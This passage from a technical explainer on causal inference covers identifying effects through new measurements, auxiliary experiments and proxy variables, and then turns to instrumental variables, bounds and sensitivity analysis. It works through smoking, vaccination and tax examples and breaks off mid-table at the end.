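If an effect was not identifiable before, expanding an arrow with a measured mediator never makes back-door adjustment possible. An analyst who looks only for confounders to adjust for will therefore overlook every useful mediator. Sometimes the analyst needs more than one new measurement. For example, if a drug affects heart disease through both blood pressure and weight, and shares a different hidden cause with each of them, the two chains have no edge in common, so at least two new variables are needed.

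The three conditions can also miss a useful edge. Suppose the city in the job-training example has no record of who received a free place. The graph is then W → X → Y with W ↔ X and W ↔ Y, where W is the aptitude test, X the course and Y a job. The only hedge contains all four edges, so expanding any of them works. The first two conditions find the other three edges but miss W → X. Recording the free places expands that arrow and gives the Napkin graph again.

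To find every useful edge, Väänänen and colleagues modify the ID algorithm to continue after a failure and collect the obstruction from each branch. Their method keeps the edges that could break all of these obstructions, expands each one in turn and runs the ordinary test. With n variables, it tests at most 2n − 2 candidates, because a hedge needs at most n − 1 arrows and n − 1 bidirected edges. The training graph reaches this limit, with 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 edges. In dense graphs with 160 variables, the method was typically about 1,900 times faster than testing every edge.

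They also checked every non-identifiable effect of one variable on another in graphs of two to six variables, counting only graphs in which all variables are ancestors of the outcome. The last four columns give percentages of cases.

| Variables | Cases | Only a mediator works | Only a common cause works | Either works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 69.2 | 7.7 |
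| 4 | 2,010 | 24.2 | 11.3 | 45.2 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 513,602 | 29.0 | 11.3 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 468,747,580 | 31.0 | 9.1 | 15.2 | 44.8 |

With six variables, one well-chosen measurement is enough in 55 per cent of cases. Measuring some mediator is enough in 46 per cent, and measuring some common cause in only 24 per cent. These figures give every possible graph equal weight, so they do not measure how often one measurement would be enough in a real study. The three quick conditions determine the status of every edge in at least 90 per cent of cases, and the first two find a useful edge in at least 99.96 per cent of the cases that have one.

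New measurements require no intervention, but the guarantee depends on the strong assumption that N carries the whole mechanism behind the edge and shares no hidden cause with any other variable. Gym visits probably violate this assumption, since people with more free time go more often, and free time also affects their exercise and diet. The chain X ↔ B ↔ N then connects membership to its new child, and the effect is still not identifiable. Likewise, recording one common cause out of several leaves the bidirected edge in place. The method shows where a new variable could help, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a suitable one exists.

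### Experiments on other variables

Randomising a variable removes every edge into it, so researchers do not have to argue that it has no hidden confounders. Randomising another variable can help even when the treatment itself cannot be randomised.

Suppose researchers want to know how high cholesterol (X) affects heart disease (Y). They cannot assign cholesterol levels, but they can assign diets (D). In this example, diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol. A hidden gene influences both diet (through appetite) and cholesterol, and hidden stress influences both diet and the heart. The graph is D → X → Y with D ↔ X and D ↔ Y, the same shape as the training graph without the free places.

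Observational data do not identify the effect. Once the researchers assign diets at random, both bidirected edges disappear and nothing confounds cholesterol with heart disease any longer. Within the trial, an ordinary comparison of people with high and low cholesterol gives the causal effect:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, do(d))

With the probabilities from the training example, the true effect here is 0.20. A simple comparison in observational data gives 0.26, adjusting for diet gives 0.16, and the comparison within the trial gives 0.20.

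The result assumes that two edges are absent from the graph. If something hidden affected cholesterol and heart disease directly, the trial would still contain the bow arc graph, and the randomised diet could only serve as an instrumental variable, which needs further assumptions. If diet also affected the heart through blood pressure, the comparison would give the effect of cholesterol under one fixed diet, not under the diets people choose.

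General identifiability extends the question to any collection of experiments, each of which sets some of the variables and records all the others. Ordinary observational data count as an experiment that sets nothing. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim posed the problem in 2019. The version of the solution in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* starts like the ID algorithm, by dividing Y and the variables that can reach Y without passing through X into c-components. The effect is identifiable exactly when, for every c-component, there is an available experiment that sets none of its variables and whose own graph and data identify its distribution. Different c-components may use different experiments, but no c-component can combine two of them. Suppose exercise (E) also affects cholesterol and, like diet, shares one hidden cause with cholesterol and another with heart disease. A trial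 that randomises diet leaves the hedge formed by exercise, cholesterol and heart disease, and a trial that randomises exercise leaves the one formed by diet, cholesterol and heart disease. Identifying the effect takes a single trial that randomises diet and exercise together, because running the two trials separately does not identify it, however many people take part.

The original 2019 definition of general identifiability did not require positivity, without which the algorithm is unsound. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, by Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which two treatments always copy the same hidden coin, so they never differ. Two models then match on all the data, but setting the treatments to different values gives one outcome a probability of 4/9 in the first model and 5/9 in the second. Adding positivity removes the counterexample but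 invalidates the original completeness proof, which relied on models where some variable is always zero. The paper therefore supplies a new algorithm and proof.

Experiments and observational records can each contribute a part of the answer. Lee, Ghassami and Shpitser (2024), in *A General Identification Algorithm For Data Fusion Problems Under Systematic Selection*, consider the effect of prescribing an antibiotic (X) on readmission to hospital (Y). The prescription works through how fully patients comply with it (M), and hidden causes confound compliance with readmission, so observational data are not enough. In a second study, the investigator controls compliance according to the assigned treatment. Writing P₁ for the records and P₂ for this study, and C for a recorded background variable, the effect is

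P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m [Σ_c P₁(m | x, c) P₁(c)] × [Σ_x′ P₂(y | m, x′) P₁(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the prescription on compliance, which the records identify. The second is the effect of compliance on readmission, which requires the experiment. Together they form a front-door formula that uses both datasets.

Combining datasets in this way assumes that they describe the same population. Lee, Ghassami and Shpitser cite research on class size in New York that used both school records and a randomised experiment. The two sources gave significantly different estimates of the effect on test scores, probably because they covered different kinds of students. If hidden factors influence which dataset a person enters, this selection adds its own bias. Correcting for selection first and then for confounding can miss identifiable effects, even if the method for each step is complete. Lee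 and colleagues propose an algorithm that handles both at once.

### Choosing the cheapest experiment

If several experiments would work, the analyst will want the least expensive. Akbari and colleagues assign each variable a cost of intervention, which is infinite for variables that nobody can set. An experiment's cost is the sum of the costs of the variables it sets, so observation is free. For a single c-component, they prove that some single experiment costs no more than any combination of several, and that this experiment must not set any variable inside the c-component.

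The experiment has to set at least one variable in every hedge. In the example with diet and exercise, suppose a trial that sets cholesterol would cost £10 million, while randomising diet would cost £3 million and exercise £4 million. Cholesterol belongs to every hedge, so setting it would be enough. But setting both diet and exercise in the same trial would also set at least one variable in every hedge, and would cost only £7 million.

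The minimum hitting set problem is to choose the cheapest set that contains a member of every group. Akbari and colleagues show that choosing experiments is equally hard. It is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Even guaranteeing a cost within less than a logarithmic factor of the minimum is hard. Their algorithm finds either the optimum or an answer within a logarithmic factor of it. They also give faster heuristics, which came close to the minimum cost on random graphs.

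Sometimes the only useful experiment is on the treatment itself. In the gym example, exercise and diet form the c-component that the analyst needs, so randomising either of them would not help. The two parity models for that graph would produce identical data in both trials. Recording free time would solve the problem.

### Proxies for a confounder that nobody can record

Some confounders are too vague to measure, and so widespread that randomisation can't remove them. Schott (2026), in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*, gives the example of flu vaccination (X) and hospital admission for respiratory disease (Y). Both are influenced by health awareness (U), which we have no sound way to quantify. Health awareness also influences how often people go for cancer screening (Z) and suffer traumatic injuries (W), which are both in medical records. Screening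 and injuries are proxies, meaning recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounder.

Adjusting for the proxies as if they were U removes only part of the bias. Proximal causal inference uses them differently and requires four conditions:

- Adjusting for U would be enough if someone had recorded it, and both treatments occur at every value of U.
- Given U, the outcome-side proxy W is independent of both X and Z. Vaccination and screening do not change the risk of injury.
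- Given U and X, the treatment-side proxy Z is independent of Y. Screening does not affect admissions for respiratory disease.
- Z varies enough with U, in a sense made precise below.

For fixed values of x and y, the analyst looks for numbers h(w, x) that satisfy the following equation for every z:

Σ_w h(w, x) P(w | z, x) = P(y | z, x)

The function h is called an outcome bridge function. Both probabilities in the equation come from the records. The effect is then

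P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w h(w, x) P(w)

The proof takes four steps.

1. Because Z is independent of Y given U and X, P(y | z, x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | z, x).
2. Because W is independent of X and Z given U, P(w | z, x) = Σ_u P(w | u) P(u | z, x).
3. Substituting both into the equation for h gives Σ_u [P(y | x, u) − Σ_w h(w, x) P(w | u)] P(u | z, x) = 0 for every z. If Z varies enough with U, the only solution is that the bracket is zero for every u.
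4. So P(y | x, u) = Σ_w h(w, x) P(w | u). Averaging both sides over P(u) turns the left side into P(y | do(x)) and the right side into Σ_w h(w, x) P(w).

For a numerical case, let half the population be health-aware. Of the aware, 75 per cent are vaccinated and 75 per cent screened, compared with 25 per cent for each among the rest. The risk of injury is 0.1 for the aware and 0.3 for others. The risk of admission is 0.5 − 0.1X − 0.3U, so vaccination lowers it by 0.10. The records show the following:

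| Vaccinated | Screened | P(W=1 \| Z, X), injury | P(Y=1 \| Z, X), admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| no | no | 0.28 | 0.47 |

A simple comparison makes vaccination look much too effective, with a difference of −0.25, and adjusting for both proxies only reduces this to −0.21. The equation for h has the solution h(1) = 1.45 and h(0) = −0.05 for vaccinated people, and h(1) = 1.55 and h(0) = 0.05 for the unvaccinated. These numbers are not probabilities and may lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Since 20 per cent of the population has an injury,

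P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.2 × 1.45 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.25

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.2 × 1.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.35

The difference is −0.10, which is the true effect. The calculation works because, at a given vaccination status, the admission rate changes 1.5 times as much as the injury rate when screening changes. Vaccinated people have an injury rate of 0.15, which is 0.05 below the population's, so their admission rate of 0.175 is too low by 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

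### Why nobody can fully check the proxy conditions

For discrete variables, let P(W | Z, x) be the matrix with a row for each value of W and a column for each value of Z. If both proxies have k values and this matrix is invertible, the equation has exactly one solution, the row of probabilities P(y | z, x) multiplied by the inverse matrix. In the example, the matrix is invertible exactly when the injury rate differs between screened and unscreened people with the same vaccination status, which the analyst can check in the records.

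But step 3 of the proof needs another matrix, P(U | Z, x), which contains the hidden variable, to have linearly independent rows. Z must therefore have at least as many values as U. *The Proximal ID Algorithm* (Shpitser, Wood-Doughty and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) states that each proxy must have at least as many categories as the hidden confounder.

The observed matrix P(W | Z, x) is the product of P(W | U) and P(U | Z, x). If it is invertible, the hidden condition is guaranteed when U has exactly k values, but not when U has more. The records can show that U has at least k values but never that it has exactly k, since a value of U could always be split into two.

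The error can be large. Suppose the hidden confounder is age, and the population has equal numbers of children, working-age adults and old people. Children and old people have a vaccination rate of 0.8 and an admission risk of 0.5 if unvaccinated, while both figures are 0.2 for working-age adults. Vaccination again lowers everyone's risk by 0.10. The proxies are wearing glasses, with rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three groups, and hearing loss, with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All the independence conditions hold and the observed matrices are invertible. Yet the formula gives an admission risk of 0.37 with vaccination and 0.30 without it, so the vaccine appears to cause admissions. Two binary proxies that become steadily more common with age cannot correct for the confounding when vaccination rates and admission risks are high among both children and old people.

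This favours measuring many proxies with many categories, as Shpitser and colleagues recommend. But each additional proxy must also satisfy the independence conditions, which are assumptions of the graph and may not be testable from the records. In the vaccination example, suppose screening visits directly lower the risk of admission by 0.04, perhaps because doctors treat early symptoms. The formula then gives an effect of −0.06 instead of −0.10. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying an effect from many proxies when some are invalid.

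### Combining proxies with the ID algorithm

The proximal formula covers one treatment and one pattern of confounding. The Proximal ID algorithm applies it inside larger graphs. Ordinary hidden variables remain bidirected edges, while hidden variables with suitable proxies stay in the graph as nodes. The algorithm then fixes variables one at a time, as in the one-line version of ID. If a variable is not fixable in the usual way, the algorithm may fix it by solving an equation for h in the distribution obtained so far. Proximal ID still identifies every effect that ID identifies.

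One example combines proxies with the front-door idea. A treatment affects an outcome both directly and through a recorded mediator M, and a hidden confounder with two proxies, Z and W, affects both treatment and outcome. The front-door formula fails because of the direct effect. The basic proximal formula also fails, because Z affects M and M affects W, so the proxies are not independent given the confounder. But M shares no hidden causes with the other variables, so the algorithm can fix it first. This cuts the path from Z to W through M, and the proxies then satisfy the proximal formula's conditions in the resulting distribution.

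In *The Proximal ID Algorithm*, each use of W in an equation normally sums it out of the main distribution, which may leave too few proxies for later steps. Schott's extended bridge functions avoid this loss. They treat the pair (Y, W) as the outcome and solve

Σ_w′ h(y, w, w′, x) P(w′ | z, x) = P(y, w | z, x)

The joint distribution after the intervention is then

P(y, w, z | do(x)) = Σ_w′ h(y, w, w′, x) P(w′, z)

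Because both proxies remain in the result, the analyst can also find the effect of vaccination among people with a past injury. The extension needs stronger assumptions, including that Z is independent of Y given W, U and X. Schott proves it for discrete variables when the matrix is invertible, and for continuous variables assuming the equation has a solution.

Another extension covers front-door graphs in which hidden confounders also affect the mediator. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) gives three ways to identify an effect in these graphs if informative proxies for the mediator's hidden confounders are available. The confounding between treatment and outcome can still take any form.

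Proxies can also stand in for an unrecorded outcome. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (Guo, Ghassami and colleagues, 2026) uses three proxies that are independent of one another given the outcome, treatment and recorded confounders. Unlike the bridge function, which never reconstructs U, this method recovers the joint distribution that includes the hidden outcome. It therefore requires knowing which values the outcome can take and how to tell them apart.

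An answer from the Proximal ID algorithm is weaker than one from ID, which holds in every positive model with the given graph. The proximal answer holds only in models where the proxies depend strongly enough on the hidden confounder and the equations have solutions. Shpitser and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm is complete, so its failure does not prove that the available proxies are useless. They also argue that no algorithm can choose the proxies without human insight, because the choice depends on what the hidden confounder is and how each proxy relates to it.

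## Settling for less: stronger assumptions, bounds and sensitivity analysis

Sometimes an analyst whose graph contains a hedge cannot record another variable, run an experiment or find usable proxies. The analyst can then add an assumption that the graph cannot express, such as a linear effect, which may rule out enough models to leave a single answer. Or the analyst can keep the original assumptions and report the range of answers they allow.

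### Instrumental variables

Suppose the analyst has no record of tar or genotype but knows the local cigarette tax, Z. The graph is Z → X → Y with X ↔ Y. Z is an instrumental variable because it influences the treatment, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

The effect of smoking is still not identifiable, because {Y} and {X, Y} form the same hedge as in the bow arc graph. The ID algorithm adds Z to the variables acted on, drops it at line 7 and fails at line 5. Levis, Kennedy and Keele (2024) likewise say in *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* that, without further assumptions, an instrument allows at most bounds on the treatment's effects or a test of whether the treatment affects anyone.

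A linear model removes the ambiguity. Let Y = βX + H, where H collects everything else that influences Y. Z is independent of H, so Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, X), and therefore

β = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X)

An instrument would distinguish the three otherwise indistinguishable linear models from the earlier discussion of hedges, which have effects of 1, 0.5 and 0. In each model, X is the sum of a hidden confounder and independent noise of variance 1. If someone could record that noise and use it as the instrument Z, Cov(Z, X) would be 1 in every model, while Cov(Z, Y) would be 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively.

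Economists use the ratio to separate supply from demand. In an example from *Instrumental Variables* (2014), a regression of the quantity of fish sold on its price mixes buyers' behaviour with sellers'. Storms at sea reduce the catch but give buyers no obvious reason to want more or less fish at a given price. The slope of the demand curve is therefore the effect of the weather on the logarithm of quantity divided by its effect on the logarithm of price. This relies on the strong assumption that a given percentage change in price has the same effect at every price and on every day.

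The variables in the cigarette tax example are binary. As before, the high tax halves the smoking rate among both carriers and non-carriers of the genotype.

| | Low tax | High tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who smoke | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share with cancer | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The ratio is 0.06 / 0.25 = 0.24, which matches the true effect because smoking adds the same 0.24 to the risk of carriers and non-carriers, a condition known as homogeneity. Levis and colleagues say such conditions are often implausible or hard to verify. Suppose smoking adds 0.36 to the risk of carriers and 0.12 to the risk of non-carriers. The average effect is still 0.24, but the tax now lowers the cancer rate by 0.078, and the ratio is 0.078 / 0.25 = 0.312.

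### Monotonicity

In 1994 Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist asked what the ratio means when effects differ between people. As *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) recounts, they began by observing that a valid instrument "is not enough to identify any average treatment effect". An instrument may move some people into treatment and others out of it, and the resulting changes in outcome can cancel. For example, a tax rise might make 20 per cent of the population give up smoking, lowering each person's cancer risk by 0.10, and make another 5 per cent start, raising each person's risk by 0.40. Smoking would fall by 15 percentage points but the cancer rate would not change, so the ratio would be zero even though smoking harms both groups.

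Monotonicity excludes this by assuming that the instrument never moves anyone in the opposite direction. In the tax example, that leaves three groups:

- 25 per cent smoke whatever the tax.
- 50 per cent do not smoke whatever the tax.
- 25 per cent, the compliers, smoke only if the tax is low.

The tax does not change the behaviour of the first two groups, and it affects cancer only through smoking, so the whole difference in cancer rates comes from the compliers. Their average effect, called the local average treatment effect, is 0.078 / 0.25 = 0.312. It exceeds the population's 0.24 because carriers respond more strongly to the tax and make up 80 per cent of compliers: 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.312.

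Randomised trials in which patients do not always follow their assignment have the same structure. Levis and colleagues discuss REFLUX, a British trial that assigned people with acid reflux to surgery or medication. Of the 178 patients assigned to surgery, 67 received medication instead, and 10 of the 179 assigned to medication had surgery. If nobody would do the opposite of whatever they were assigned, compliers make up about 57 per cent of the patients (111/178 − 10/179). The trial can identify the effect of surgery on quality of life for compliers, but not for the remaining 43 per cent.

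The data can confirm that an instrument is associated with the treatment. They can sometimes refute the other two conditions, but an analyst who relies on those conditions has to justify them with subject knowledge. Random assignment guarantees that Z shares no hidden cause with Y, but not that Z affects Y only through the treatment.

### Known mechanisms and the shape of the noise

Knowing that one variable completely determines another can also make an effect identifiable. Suppose the legal driving age influences both whether young people own a car (X) and whether they have an accident (Y), and nobody has recorded it. The graph contains X → Y with X ↔ Y, so the ID algorithm fails. But each country has one driving age. An analyst who knows everyone's country A can compare people within countries, which holds the driving age fixed even if the analyst has no idea what it is:

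P(y | do(x)) = Σ_a P(a) P(y | a, x)

In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) derive this formula for a graph with a hidden variable of this kind and show how to test for such cases in general. They also prove that if every variable known to be deterministic has at least one hidden input, knowing this does not change which effects are identifiable.

Other methods use features of the noise. If X causes Y in a linear model without hidden confounders and the noise is Gaussian, a model with the arrow reversed fits the data equally well. If the noise is non-Gaussian, regressing Y on X leaves a residual that is independent of X, whereas regressing X on Y leaves one that is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, this asymmetry is enough to recover every arrow of a chain X → Y →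 W and therefore the effect of X on W, which conditional independences alone do not determine. Hidden confounders add further components to the variables, so comparing residuals in this way no longer works.

Unequal variances can help even when confounders are hidden. Zou, Li and Lin (2026), in *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding*, build on a 2012 result by Lewbel for a linear model in which the candidate instrument may affect the outcome directly:

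X = aZ + e_X and Y = βX + cZ + e_Y

The hidden confounder makes e_X and e_Y correlated. Let r_X and r_Y be what remains of X and Y after regressing each on Z, so that r_X = e_X and r_Y = βe_X + e_Y. If the variance of e_X changes with Z while the product e_X e_Y is uncorrelated with Z, then

β = Cov(Z, r_X r_Y) / Cov(Z, r_X²)

In words, Z must change how much the treatment varies without changing how strongly it is confounded. Zou and colleagues extend the idea to networks of variables whose causal order is unknown, and their method does not require a valid instrument.

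All these formulas return a number whether or not their restriction is true. In the earlier example with unequal effects, an analyst who assumed homogeneity would report 0.312 for the whole population instead of 0.24.

### Bounds without further assumptions

An analyst who cannot defend any such restriction can still limit the effect. As in the discussion of the bow arc graph, an intervention changes nothing for people who have X = x anyway, and those of them with outcome y make up P(x, y) of the population. The rest make up 1 − P(x), and the unknown rate of outcome y among them can be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

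P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

Without M, we know only P(x, y) in the running example. Half the population smokes, and the cancer rate is 0.77 among smokers and 0.23 among non-smokers, so P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.385 and P(X=0, Y=1) = 0.115.

0.385 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) ≤ 0.885

0.115 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) ≤ 0.615

The effect of smoking is the first probability minus the second. It is lowest when the first probability is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, which gives 0.385 − 0.615 = −0.23. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 0.885 − 0.115 = 0.77. The data are therefore compatible with smoking causing a lot of cancer or preventing some.

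Collecting more records of X and Y cannot determine the sign of the effect. For binary variables, the lower bound on the effect is −P(X=1, Y=0) − P(X=0, Y=1), which lies between −1 and 0, and the upper bound is 1 higher, so the interval always contains zero. The interval is half as wide as the range from −1 to 1 that is possible without data.

Weaker assumptions than homogeneity narrow the interval without reducing it to a point:

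| Assumption | Effect of smoking |
|---|---|
| None beyond the graph | −0.23 to 0.77 |
| The tax is a valid instrument | −0.11 to 0.64 |
| Smoking never prevents anyone's cancer | 0 to 0.77 |
| The same, and smokers would have at least as much cancer as non-smokers if both groups smoked or neither did | 0 to 0.54 |

The second row uses the fact that P(y | do(x)) is the same in low-tax and high-tax areas. Each area gives its own bounds, and the analyst keeps the tighter ones. In high-tax areas, three quarters of people do not smoke, which limits the cancer rate without smoking to between 0.25 and 0.50. The last two rows exclude a protective effect, but only because the analyst assumed there is none.

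### The tightest bounds for any discrete graph

In larger graphs, the bounds are much harder to find by hand. A general method relies on the fact that recorded variables with finitely many values can respond to their causes in only finitely many ways. A hidden genotype may be as complicated as one likes, but for any one person the unrecorded causes together settle just two things: whether the person smokes, and whether the person would get cancer with and without smoking. There are two possibilities for the first and four for the second, so eight types of people are enough to represent every model of the bow arc graph. The four possible responses to smoking are:

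- harmed: cancer only with smoking
- protected: cancer only without smoking
- doomed: cancer either way
- immune: no cancer either way

The effect of smoking is the share of people it harms minus the share it protects. Each observed group contains two types of people in unknown proportions.

| Observed | Share | Possible responses | Contribution to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker with cancer | 0.385 | harmed or doomed | 0 to 0.385 |
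| Smoker without cancer | 0.115 | protected or immune | −0.115 to 0 |
| Non-smoker with cancer | 0.115 | protected or doomed | −0.115 to 0 |
| Non-smoker without cancer | 0.385 | harmed or immune | 0 to 0.385 |
| All | 1 | | **−0.23 to 0.77** |

Finding the proportions that minimise or maximise the effect is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the target and all the constraints are sums with fixed weights. Because some model attains each end of the interval, no valid method can give tighter bounds from the same information.

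Alexander Balke and Pearl applied this idea to the instrumental-variable graph in 1994, using 16 types. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended it to every causal graph whose recorded variables are discrete. They prove that one can replace each hidden variable, even a continuous one, with a variable that has a fixed, finite number of states, without losing any interventional or counterfactual distribution. One can find a sufficient number by counting, for each member of the hidden variable's c-component, the functions that could determine that member from its recorded causes, and then multiplying the counts. The resulting models are called canonical. Minimising and maximising the effect over all canonical models that reproduce the data gives the tightest possible bounds. Data from an experiment on another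 variable add equations to this optimisation, so they can narrow the interval even if they do not identify the effect.

The difficulty is the size of the program. With ten levels of smoking and a binary outcome, the bow arc graph needs 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 types, and with a ten-level outcome it needs 100 billion. If several independent hidden variables act within one c-component, their probabilities multiply, so the program is in general polynomial, not linear, and can take exponentially long to solve. Autobounds, a program by Duarte and colleagues, narrows an interval step by step and keeps it valid at every stage. But such methods may fail to converge on more complex problems, according to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026). Some researchers now train neural networks to output the bounds directly.

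*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) determines when a single linear program is enough to compute the bounds, for graphs with at most two hidden causes in each c-component. Its Python package runs the ID algorithm first and computes bounds only if the effect is not identifiable.

One of Bellot's examples shows that the interval can be narrow even when the graph contains a hedge. It has the same graph as the earlier case of exercise, body weight and knee pain, in which a hidden interest in healthy eating affects exercise and weight but not the knees. With Bellot's numbers, the effect of a lack of exercise on being overweight lies anywhere between −0.40 and 0.60. Being overweight raises the risk of knee pain only from 0.4 to 0.6, so the effect of a lack of exercise on knee pain is 0.2 times its effect on being overweight, and lies between −0.08 and 0.12. If the hidden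 cause also affected the knees, the interval would run from −0.48 to 0.52.

Bounds can also depend on variables that the ID algorithm discards because they are not ancestors of the outcome. Bellot gives a graph in which a measured effect of the outcome shares a hidden cause with the treatment. Using that variable narrows the interval for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) from 0.017 to 0.618 to one that lies inside 0.021 to 0.583.

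### Limiting the strength of the confounder

The interval from −0.23 to 0.77 allows for confounders of any strength, including one that completely determines who smokes. Sensitivity analysis asks how the interval changes if the confounder can be only so strong. A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It compares the odds of treatment among people with a given value u of the hidden confounder with the odds in the whole population:

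1/Λ ≤ [P(X=1 | u) / P(X=0 | u)] ÷ [P(X=1) / P(X=0)] ≤ Λ for every u

If some confounders are recorded, the comparison is between people with the same values of those confounders. When Λ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on treatment. In the running example, the odds of smoking are 4 to 1 for carriers, 1 to 4 for non-carriers, and 1 to 1 for the whole population, so the true Λ is 4.

The limit adds only linear constraints to the program over types, as Bellot points out. Since half the population smokes, no type can be more than Λ times as common among non-smokers as among smokers, or the reverse. Smokers without cancer make up 0.115 of the population, so non-smokers who would also stay healthy if they smoked make up at most 0.115Λ. This gives

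P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) ≥ 1 − 0.115 − 0.115Λ

By the same argument, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is at most 0.115 + 0.115Λ, so the effect is at least 0.77 − 0.23Λ. This formula applies until it reaches zero at Λ = 3.35. For larger Λ, the lower limit is 0.77/Λ − 0.23. Similar reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.77 − 0.23/Λ.

| Λ | Effect of smoking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.31 to 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| 3.35 | 0 to 0.70 |
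| 4 | −0.04 to 0.71 |
| no limit | −0.23 to 0.77 |

With many recorded confounders or a continuous outcome, analysts have to estimate these limits statistically. Early methods could give wider intervals than necessary. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) introduced a method whose interval is never wider than its predecessor's and converges to the tightest possible interval if the analyst can estimate the outcome's quantiles consistently.

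The data do not determine Λ, so the analyst has to defend a value. One approach is to report the value of Λ at which the conclusion changes. Here a confounder could explain away the whole harmful effect only if it multiplied or divided the odds of smoking by at least 3.35, and readers can judge whether they know of anything that strong. Another approach is to compare the hidden confounder with recorded ones. Suppose people whose parents smoked have twice the population's odds of smoking, and everyone else has half. An analyst might argue that no unrecorded influence is likely to be stronger than that, set Λ = 2 and report an effect between 0.31 and 0.66. This argument would be wrong in the running example, where the genotype's influence is twice as strong as the parents' and the true effect, 0.24, lies outside the interval.

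A single Λ must also cover every person, so if a hidden factor has an extreme influence on a small group, Λ has to be large for the entire population. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) mentions the criticism that this makes the model too pessimistic, and proposes limiting the confounder's average influence instead. That may be more realistic, but the average influence is no more observable than the maximum.

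### A single number or an interval

Researchers disagree about whether bounds or a single number is more useful for making decisions. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) argues that both usual ways of getting a single number from an instrument have a serious drawback: homogeneity is often implausible, and the effect among compliers may not hold for the population. It aims for tight bounds on the average effect instead. The argument for a single number is that an interval that always contains zero can never show whether a treatment helps or harms, while monotonicity is plausible in many studies and gives a definite answer about compliers, who are a real group of people.

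How much the second drawback matters depends on the decision. A government considering a higher tax in low-tax areas needs the effect of the tax, not of smoking. That effect is identifiable, and in the original example the tax lowers the cancer rate from 0.50 to 0.44. Someone planning a different measure that raises the price of cigarettes might reasonably use the effect among compliers, because the measure would probably change the behaviour of similar people. For a total ban, the relevant figure is the average effect, which the compliers' 0.312 overstates if smoking harms carriers more.

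A compromise is to assume that effects differ between groups by no more than some amount r. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) derives bounds from this kind of assumption. Compliers make up a quarter of the population here, and their average effect is 0.312. If the average effect in each of the other groups is within r of that, the population's average effect is within 0.75r of 0.312. With r = 0.2, it lies between 0.16 and 0.46. This interval contains the true value of 0.24, and it shows that the effect is positive if the analyst can justify r.

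*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data contain no information about where in the interval the effect lies. The data therefore don't support using the midpoint as a best guess. Models A, B and C all produce the same interval, with midpoint 0.27, but their effects are 0.24, 0 and 0.54.

The sign of an effect is often enough to make a decision, as van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026) note in *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. In the linear systems they study, hidden confounding leaves the sign undetermined for some datasets but not for others. Other decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose a health service would fund a programme against smoking if smoking raised the risk of cancer by at least 0.10. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the lower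 limit on the effect stays above 0.10 as long as Λ is below 2.9. The service then has to judge whether a hidden confounder could change the odds of smoking by that factor. An estimate of 0.24 from the tax would also favour the programme, but to rely on it the service would have to judge whether smoking harms everyone equally.

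## Estimating an effect once a formula exists

When an effect is identifiable, the analyst can compute it from P(v) without bounds or extra assumptions. In practice, the analyst has only a finite sample from P(v), and the formula may condition on combinations of values that are rare or missing in the sample.

### Combinations that never occur

Suppose doctors always prescribe two drugs, X₁ and X₂, together or not at all. The first can affect only headaches (Y₁) and the second only nausea (Y₂). One hidden factor influences both prescriptions and another influences both symptoms, so the graph is X₁ → Y₁ and X₂ → Y₂, with X₁ ↔ X₂ and Y₁ ↔ Y₂. No bidirected edge joins a drug to a symptom, and the algorithm returns

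P(y₁, y₂ | do(x₁, x₂)) = P(y₁ | x₁, x₂) P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂)

The counterexample mentioned earlier from *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* uses this graph and needs no experimental data. In both of its models, each symptom occurs in half of the patients, whatever they take. The drugs change only how often patients have both symptoms or neither.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
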